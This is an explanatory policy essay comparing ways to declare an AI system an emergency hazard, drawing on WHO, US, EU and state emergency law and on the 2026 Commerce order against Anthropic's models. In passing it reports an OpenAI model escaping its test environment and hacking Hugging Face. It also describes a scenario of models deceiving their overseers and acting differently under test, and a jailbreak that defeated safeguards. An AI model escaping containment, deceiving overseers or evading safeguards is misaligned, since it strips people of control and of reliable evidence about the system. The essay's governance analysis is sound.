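# Who should have authority to declare an AI system an emergency hazard

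## What it means to declare an AI system an emergency hazard

An emergency hazard declaration is an official finding that a particular AI system poses a grave and imminent danger. The finding lets a government restrict the system immediately, before the ordinary legal process is complete. This power is needed when a model already in public use appears to be causing serious harm, or helping people cause it, and the company that built it disagrees or is slow to act. The evidence may remain incomplete for weeks, but someone has to decide within hours whether the model keeps running.

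The United States did something close to declaring an AI system an emergency hazard in June 2026. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so the order in effect required a worldwide shutdown, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone late that evening, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

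The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Writing three days after the letter, Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Commerce lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

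### What a declaration is not

Declaring an AI system an emergency hazard is most similar to licensing or recalling a product, but a declaration is meant for periods when waiting for either process to finish would be dangerous. Licensing requires an authority to examine a product before it is sold. A recall removes a product after sale, usually once a regulator has investigated and the maker has responded. Both processes can take months and can end in a permanent decision.

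The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 5102* (2017), which covers the transport of hazardous materials, defines an "imminent hazard" as a condition with a substantial likelihood that death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial endangerment may occur before the foreseeable end of a formal proceeding to lessen the risk. How soon the harm must be expected therefore depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If a formal proceeding on an AI system takes months and a widely used model can cause harm in days, almost any serious danger will count as imminent, so declarations will have to be kept rare mainly by requiring the harm to be grave.

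Existing AI statutes mostly deal with ordinary regulation rather than emergencies. An April 2026 column in The Progressive objected that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two leading state measures on AI catastrophe, provide for continuing oversight but not for a crisis. The column called for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

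An emergency hazard declaration names one AI system and binds those who run it. A general state of emergency is much broader, giving a government extra powers over the public, such as curfews, requisition and emergency spending. A government might need both at once, for instance if an AI system had disabled a power grid. But if a government had to declare a state of emergency to stop one model, it would be taking on far more power than it needed, and might well hesitate for that reason.

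Companies already sell switches for stopping AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should not run without a valid authorization. Neither example settles who may order a shutdown, or when. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill, rightly puts the technical capability to stop a model and the authority to order its use in separate subsections, because either can exist without the other. A developer may have a switch that works perfectly but that no official can lawfully make it use. In June the technical capability fell short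 instead, because the government wanted to exclude foreigners and the only switch Anthropic could rely on excluded everybody.

### The working parts

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ask who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. A complete design has to settle a little more than this:

- The declarer is the person or body with legal authority to make the declaration.
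- The trigger is the legal test that the facts must meet before the declarer may act.
- Advice is what the declarer must hear, and from whom, before deciding.
- The order is the binding instruction to a company to slow, restrict or shut down the system.
- Duration is how long the order lasts and what brings it to an end.
- Appeal is the route by which the company can get a second decision, from the agency or from a court.

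A 1970 American railway statute covers nearly all of this in three short subsections. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, the Secretary of Transportation makes the declaration after deciding, through testing, inspection, investigation or research, that an unsafe condition or practice has caused an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant harm to the environment. The Secretary may then immediately order any necessary restrictions, without the hearing that railway safety orders otherwise need. The order must describe the hazard and explain how the railway can obtain relief.

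The order can last as long as the emergency does, but if someone petitions for review and the review is unfinished 30 days after the order, it lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues. The section requires no outside advice. It does allow a railway worker who may face imminent injury to sue to compel an order if the Secretary has no reasonable basis for not issuing one. Such a remedy for official inaction is easy to forget when drafting an emergency power.

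The June order looks thin next to that statute. Outsiders could see who had made the declaration and what was ordered, but not much else. Commerce had not published its legal basis, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics of the security concern. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic, which received the order and has an obvious interest in the matter, agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

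Two years earlier, in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to prepare several of these in advance. They recommended response plans for specific scenarios, with "red lines" or triggers to activate them, and a clear division of responsibility among agencies.

### What exactly an order would stop

An emergency order has to specify its target, because "AI" can mean a model or a system. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs using billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A system is what people use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system combining several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An order against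 ChatGPT would leave other companies' products running on the same models, while an order against the models would shut down those products too. If the fault lies in the surrounding software, such as a missing filter or an agent with too many permissions, stopping the model may be unnecessary.

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer puts it to use, and may be the same company or a hospital, a bank or a small software firm that rents access. An emergency order to a developer also affects its deployers, who had no part in the dispute and may have had no warning.

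Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because that standard keeps changing, legislators use money and computing power as stand-ins. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would start with systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, and with companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Officials can check these figures fairly easily, but the figures don't measure danger. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computation when it runs, which a threshold based on training would miss.

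The strongest models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and can cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but no one can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can strip out the safeguards. Declaring an open-weight model an emergency hazard may still be worthwhile as a warning to hosts and deployers, but the order that follows cannot shut down every copy.

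Loss of control is the danger that most clearly calls for an emergency power, but definitions of it vary widely. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. By that point, an order to the developer may come too late. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is much broader and would count any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes many ordinary malfunctions. A workable definition for emergency law lies between the two and covers an AI system that acts outside its developer's instructions and safeguards in a way the developer cannot readily stop.

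In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in their strong sense. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the incident to the House bill. The incident fell well short of the strong definition, but it makes loss of control in the weaker sense hard to treat as hypothetical.

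### Two ways to be wrong

A declarer may have only hours to decide, and can err by failing to act on a real danger or by halting a safe system that people depend on. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

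People can miss a real danger without being lazy or corrupt. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, tests show a new model approaching the ability to deceive the scientists who oversee it. Its everyday behaviour looks helpful, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if the helpfulness were false. The developer doubts its own safeguards but fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, and the employees who worry most do not know which official to call. Because no one ever has evidence that would settle the matter, anyone who insists on certainty before declaring an emergency will not act in time.

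Declaring an emergency by mistake also harms people. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model spreads to everything built on it. A shutdown spreads the same way. A mistaken halt can also weaken protection against the danger that prompted it. Anthropic says the capability at issue in June is one that security staff use every day to defend computer systems.

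A rule of halting an AI system when in doubt must specify how much doubt justifies a halt, and about what. The rule has some merit because a halt, unlike a catastrophe, is reversible. Fable 5, for example, came back after about three weeks. But an interruption in a hospital may do harm that restoring the system can't undo, and a rule that requires only weak evidence will lead to frequent halts. Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a halt, the same standard would stop essentially every new model from every frontier developer, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. The argument is self-serving, but Bengio and colleagues support its factual premise, reporting that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

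A lower trigger for declaring an emergency means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. Time limits and appeals leave the number of initial mistakes roughly the same, but they shorten each false alarm, so a low trigger does less harm when a government can review declarations quickly. Milder orders, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving critical users to an earlier version, also do less harm than a shutdown if the alarm is false, but they protect less if the danger is real.

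### How far the public health comparison goes

Public health officials have long faced this trade-off, and Wasil and colleagues draw on pandemic preparedness, among other fields. Early in an outbreak, nobody knows how deadly or contagious the disease is, and by the time reliable data are available, it has spread. False alarms also do harm, since travel and trade suffer and the public may take the next warning less seriously. The comparison carries over fairly well to a widely used AI model.

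Unlike a virus, an AI system has an owner, who may hire lawyers to defend it and may lose revenue if it is withdrawn. The owner also holds most of the evidence. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. A government may also have reasons to play down an outbreak, but a laboratory with a patient's sample can study the pathogen for itself. An outside scientist needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model, and may then find that the model behaves differently when the setting looks like a test.

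A false alarm about an AI system also does a different kind of harm from a false alarm about a disease. Much of the harm from halting a safe AI system comes from losing the system, whereas the harm from an unnecessary health emergency comes from the countermeasures, since the disease itself has no value to lose.

The law of product and workplace hazards is the better guide on these points. It deals with dangerous things whose owners profit from them, know more about them than the inspector does, and have a right to contest the order. The railway statute's provisions on relief and review make sense only because there is an owner to use them. This body of law handles spread less well, because a fault in a popular model, unlike an unsafe bridge in one place, can appear at the same moment in every product built on that model.

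The best comparison for an emergency declaration depends partly on whether the model's weights are public. If they are closed, one company can withdraw the model, so an emergency order resembles an order to stop using a dangerous machine. Once copies of an open-weight model are circulating, nobody can withdraw it, and officials can do roughly what they can do about a new pathogen: warn people, track where it turns up and help those at risk protect themselves.

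## How public health emergencies are declared

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Older versions of these rules covered only a short list of named diseases, so they were little use when SARS, a new virus, spread in 2003. Governments responded with WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), in force since 2007, which replaced the list with a general test for any event that could spread disease across borders. Drafters of an AI emergency trigger face the same choice between listing known dangers and describing danger in general, and SARS is a fair argument for the general test.

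### How a report reaches WHO

The procedure normally starts in the country where the event happens. Officials there work through a decision instrument, a flow chart in Annex 2 of the IHR, which has four questions:

- Does the event seriously affect people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is it reasonably likely to spread to other countries?
- Are other countries reasonably likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

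The state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The last question is about how other countries might react, so a government may have to report an outbreak partly because its neighbours might close their borders.

A state must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype, without first working through the questions in the flow chart. Officials must always run certain other diseases through the flow chart, including cholera, pneumonic plague and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Diseases in the first group are automatically reportable but not automatically emergencies, and the bar for declaring an emergency is much higher than the bar for reporting a case.

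The state has 24 hours to notify WHO after its officials have assessed the information. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current wording. Under Annex 1, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government can therefore meet every deadline and still take three days to notify WHO after the news reaches the capital, and no deadline applies until someone notices the outbreak. After notifying, the state must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it is taking.

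Because a government may prefer to keep quiet, the IHR let WHO take up reports from other sources, which in practice may be doctors, journalists or foreign governments. States that find imported or exported cases pointing to a danger abroad must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. Before acting on a report, WHO must put it to the country concerned and try to verify it. The country has 24 hours to reply with whatever information is available. If it turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. WHO cannot send inspectors without the country's consent.

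### How the Director-General decides

One person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). By definition, the event must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. Because the definition says "potentially", the Director-General need not show that coordination is already necessary.

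Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected state
- the Annex 2 decision instrument
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

The article sets no threshold for cases or deaths and no weighting among these items, so two Directors-General could disagree in good faith about the same evidence.

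The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee for each event. Under Article 48, the Director-General picks outside experts suited to it, mainly from a roster that WHO maintains, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. WHO has published members' names since 2011. Article 49 entitles the affected state to put its views to the committee, but the state cannot have the meeting postponed to do so. The committee sends its views to the Director-General, who makes the final determination alone and can go against them, as happened with mpox in July 2022.

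The Director-General must first consult the affected state about a preliminary finding. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee which temporary recommendations to issue. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the question of whether there is an emergency also goes through the committee procedure. An objecting government can delay the declaration by a few days but cannot veto it.

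For years, Directors-General convened the committee before declaring a PHEIC, even when the affected state agreed. In May 2026, there was an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 15 and 16 May, laboratories in Kampala, Uganda, confirmed infections in two travellers from Congo who had no apparent link to each other. On 17 May the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments and declared a PHEIC without first convening the committee.

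WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies each part of the definition in turn. Congo's Ituri province had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples were positive, at least four health workers had died, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species. Tedros inferred that the outbreak could be much larger than the count, and called it extraordinary. The Kampala patients showed that the disease had spread internationally, and several countries had to work together to trace how far. The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, which WHO corrected after a further test came back negative. The mistake did not undermine the declaration, because the evidence of international spread came from Kampala.

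Tedros told reporters on 20 May that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee had met the day before and agreed with the declaration. Its advice informed the temporary recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), dated 22 May, five days after the declaration.

Tedros cited Article 12 as the authority for declaring an emergency before the committee had advised him, but the article is ambiguous on this point. Its paragraph on cases where the state agrees says the Director-General consults the committee about recommendations, which suggests that the declaration can come earlier. A later paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in determining whether an emergency exists. WHO's statement of 17 May listed the information it had weighed, which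 did not include committee advice because there was none yet. Tedros's reading seems more sensible, since otherwise a Director-General and a willing government would have to wait for a meeting while a virus spread. A law on AI emergencies could avoid this ambiguity by stating whether expert advice must come before the declaration or may follow it.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's member states adopted a large set of amendments to the IHR on 1 June 2024. The best known created a higher grade of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a PHEIC must come from a communicable disease and meet all of these conditions:

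- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet every condition for a pandemic emergency except the last, so the Director-General can declare one before hospitals fill up. The Director-General first decides whether the event is a PHEIC and then, using the same list of considerations, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The Bundibugyo outbreak was the first new PHEIC under the amended text, and Tedros found that it was not a pandemic emergency. WHO assessed the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally.

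The new grade is mostly a stronger warning. The articles on response and on temporary recommendations apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", so both grades lead to the same kinds of measure. Proposals made during the negotiations would have added an intermediate alert below a PHEIC, but the adopted text has none. This leaves the Director-General with a yes-or-no decision at the stage when the evidence is weakest. For AI, a lower grade would probably be more useful than a higher one, because an official might want to restrict one capability before shutting down a whole model.

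Other amendments concern what states and WHO do before and after a declaration. Each state must now name a national authority to coordinate its implementation of the IHR. A state that lacks the information to complete the decision instrument "should" now keep WHO advised, a change from "may". WHO must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency.

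Amendments to the IHR bind any state that does not reject them by a deadline, even if it never ratifies them. WHO notified governments of a set of amendments on 19 September 2024. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for those that did not. Four states had longer because they had rejected earlier amendments, from 2022, that shortened these periods. Those four had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, which were due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026.

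The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 (Aboulenein, Reuters, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). On 11 March 2026, eight days before its deadline, Slovakia's government agreed to reject them too, citing possible conflicts with human rights and the constitution (TASR, 2026, *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision*). New Zealand also rejected them, and its ministers gave different reasons. The health minister said the country had not finished its domestic procedures, while the foreign minister presented the matter on social media as a fight on the public's behalf. McLennan (2026), in *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, points out that the government had had two years to review the text and that the two ministers decided without cabinet approval.

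In April 2026, WHO listed the amended International Health Regulations as applying to 182 of the 196 states. Not all of the other 14 had rejected the amendments, since some were on the longer timetable. A state that rejects the amendments stays under the older rules, which already provide for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and require states to report potential emergencies.

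The declaration power itself gives little support to the constitutional worry, because the IHR define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice" and the amendments did not change that. A WHO declaration therefore cannot by itself close a border or a school in Slovakia. Some of the new duties are binding, such as naming a national authority, and a government could reasonably object to those.

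### The declarations so far

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs. Two of them, for polio and the 2026 Ebola outbreak, have not ended. The polio emergency has run for more than twelve years, and WHO (2026) updated its Ebola recommendations on 27 November after another committee meeting.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Not ended |
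| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika virus and related birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Not ended |

All of these were infectious diseases, although the IHR define disease "irrespective of origin or source" and can cover chemical and radioactive hazards. WHO convened no Emergency Committee after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima or the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta in Syria. Officials seem to use the power in the kinds of cases they already know, even when the legal test is broader. An AI law with a broad trigger could easily be applied just as narrowly, with declarations for cyberattacks, for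 example, but none for less familiar failures.

The declaration dates also do not show when a Director-General considered declaring an emergency and held off. WHO's committee met on COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, a week before the emergency was declared, and Tedros judged it too early to declare one. Some other declarations came much later in the outbreak, for reasons as much political as procedural.

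### The United States: one official and no required committee

American law has a much shorter procedure. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet, determine that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that one otherwise exists. The Secretary must first consult "such public health officials as may be necessary", but need not convene an outside committee or consider a set list of factors. The section gives significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks as examples of a public health emergency but does not define the term.

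The Secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of determining that a public health emergency exists. Section 319 does not require Congress to approve the determination, which lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Congress can pass a new law to correct a mistaken determination, but that is slow.

This design lets the Secretary act quickly. On 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC, Secretary Alex Azar determined that an emergency had existed since 27 January. The design also covers many kinds of problems. Secretaries have used section 319 for hurricanes and floods, and in October 2017 the acting Secretary used it for opioid addiction, which had been building for two decades. An open-ended trigger helps when the next danger is unfamiliar, but it also lets the government call any serious problem an "emergency" when it wants extra flexibility.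 That risk would be greater for AI, because the declaration would restrict a particular company's product.

### The European Union: recognition with a check by member states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can recognise a public health emergency at Union level under Article 23 of Regulation 2022/2371, which the EU adopted in November 2022 after its experience with COVID-19. There must be a serious health threat that crosses borders between member states or could do so. Its origin may be biological, chemical, environmental or unknown.

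The Commission considers any expert opinion from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, other EU agencies or an advisory committee of independent experts that the regulation sets up for this purpose. It should also tell WHO beforehand what it intends to do and share its analysis, but it does not need to wait for WHO to declare a PHEIC.

Ordinarily, the Commission must put its draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives, who vote by qualified majority and can block it. When the threat is severe or spreading too fast for that, the Commission can recognise the emergency immediately and submit the decision to the same committee within 14 days. If the committee then votes against it, the Commission must repeal it at once. Tedros, by contrast, had to rely on an ambiguous article for his authority to act first, and the committee that met two days later could only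 advise him.

### Who knows, who advises, who decides and who answers

WHO depends on the affected country for most of its evidence, because the patients, samples and hospital records are all there. The American Health Secretary is better placed, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is part of the Secretary's department and has its own laboratories, although it too relies on state health departments to report cases voluntarily. The European Commission has its own disease agency but gets much of its data from member states.

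An official judging a closed AI model is closest to WHO's position, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But unlike a sovereign state, a developer is subject to the law of the country where it operates. A national AI law could copy the IHR's reporting deadlines and its rule on outside reports, and add the inspections and penalties that WHO lacks. Ideally, the deadlines would run from when someone at the company first learns of an incident, not from when the company finishes assessing it.

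In all three systems, whoever declares the emergency has a large say in choosing the advisers. The Director-General picks the Emergency Committee, the Commission picks its independent experts, and the Secretary can consult subordinates. None of these advisers can block a declaration. Only the EU's committee of member states can do that, and its members represent governments rather than serving as scientists.

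Those who declare emergencies answer to different bodies. The Director-General answers to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states appoint the Director-General and approve WHO's budget. Those states also hold the evidence and bear the losses from a declaration, so the Director-General has good reason to stay on good terms with them. The IHR provide no court appeal against a declaration. The Secretary answers to the president, who can dismiss the Secretary at any time, and to Congress, mainly through oversight and funding. The Commission needs the votes of EU member states, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions.

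These checks are light compared with what an owner could demand before losing the use of a product, mainly because none of these declarations orders a private company to stop anything. A PHEIC leads to advice. Section 319 and the EU regulation mostly release money, loosen rules and set up joint action, and any compulsory restriction on a business needs a separate legal power. An AI emergency hazard declaration, however, would lead directly to a binding order. Its drafters can borrow the reporting duties and the single accountable decision-maker from public health law, but they will need another model for the developer's right to contest the decision.

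## Who can halt an AI system now, and who could under pending bills

As of early December 2026, no American statute written for AI lets an official stop a model because it is about to cause grave harm. The European Union has similar powers, but they work like product safety law and can take weeks or months to use. To stop AI systems sooner, officials have used laws meant for other purposes: privacy law in Italy, driving permits in California and federal export controls in the United States. Several proposals would create a US power designed for this purpose. They differ on who would decide, whether harm must already have happened and whether a judge must agree first.

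### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives national authorities power over AI systems and gives the European Commission power over the general-purpose models they are built on.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the sort of national agency that also polices unsafe toys and machinery, must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it, allowing at most 15 working days. The authority can ban or restrict the system only if the operator fails to act in time, and only in its own country.

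This ban, which the Act calls a provisional measure, takes effect before anyone outside the country has reviewed it. Authorities in other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure is legally considered justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to rule. These periods shrink to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring. One country could therefore take a dangerous system off the market within weeks while it stays on sale in a neighboring country for six months.

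An authority that needs to act quickly can shorten parts of the process. Fifteen working days is the maximum, so it could give an operator one day. It must normally allow the operator at least ten working days to respond before it decides, but when health or safety makes the decision urgent, it can decide first and hear the operator as soon as possible afterwards. The evaluation is harder to shorten because the authority needs to understand a system that somebody else built.

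Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. Withdrawal and recall are subject only to the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harsher measure, but a court would probably not accept that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

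Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties on model providers began a year earlier, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. A national authority acting under Article 79 cannot cite a breach of a duty that is not yet in force.

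The Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission may have no power over a dangerous model that only its developer's staff have used.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 is the best-known American law on frontier models, and it gives no one the power to halt one. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, describes them as largely public reporting. Large developers must also assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of frontier models. *SB 53* directs reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and authorizes the attorney general to seek civil penalties.

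The bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The shorter deadline would help in an emergency, but the statute doesn't let anyone who receives the report order the developer to stop. An officer who learned that a model was helping someone prepare a biological attack could try to arrest the person, but to restrict the model, the state would have to persuade the company or file an ordinary lawsuit.

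New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the June version would have left enforcement to the attorney general and the courts.

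In September 2026 California enacted Senate Bill 813, under which the state will certify independent verification organizations, private bodies that test AI models and check developers' safety claims. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* describes their job as reviewing models for safety risks and recommending how to deal with them, and gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to write the certification criteria. Such an organization might be the first outsider to discover that a model is dangerous, but it will have to rely on someone else to act.

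### Halts under laws written for something else

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and did not check users' ages, among other privacy problems. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its notices and giving users a way to object. This is probably the nearest European precedent for an emergency order against a widely used AI system, and it shows how fast a regulator can act when it already has the legal power. But the authority was enforcing privacy law, so it could not have halted a model that handled personal data lawfully but could help someone make a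 virus.

California's suspension of Cruise more closely resembles a response to a safety emergency. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The vehicle then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

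The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video. Either way, the regulator spent much of the three weeks between the crash and the suspension learning what Cruise's cameras had recorded at the time. The suspension still let Cruise test cars in California with a safety driver on board, so it was narrower than a shutdown. Two days after the suspension, Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless operations nationwide.

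California's action against Waymo, another driverless taxi company, was narrower still. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries, that it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and that its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

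California could act this quickly because a driverless car needs a permit. The state only has to withdraw the permit, and the company then has to show that it deserves to get it back. Developers of frontier models need no permit to release them in the United States, so an official who wants to stop a model must find another legal basis.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department based an order against Anthropic on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Bloomberg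 Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of such laws, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used rules about transferring technology to cover people who were merely using it.

Export control law is poorly suited to this purpose. It governs foreigners' access to technology, so it gives officials no direct way to stop an American from misusing a model or to stop a model that is out of control inside the United States. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review, which leaves a company with few grounds for appeal beyond the Constitution. The department also did not have to explain its decision publicly. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that six days after the letter, a bipartisan group of House members was still demanding to know why the government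 had acted and whether other companies should expect the same.

The end of the episode was just as improvised. Commerce first restored a small group of American cybersecurity firms' access to Mythos 5, and a week later it lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security problems proactively, according to DW. In his notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal of the controls on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching unauthorized users. The notice therefore gave other developers no test for whether their own models were safe enough for general use.

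### China's emergency management system

Chinese officials can act against an AI system under general emergency law. The Emergency Response Law, as revised in 2024, sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents, and grades most of them on four levels of severity. Local governments respond to smaller emergencies, and higher levels of government take over as severity grows. Officials can restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. In February 2025 the central government issued a new national emergency plan that put AI risks in the same system as epidemics and cyberattacks.

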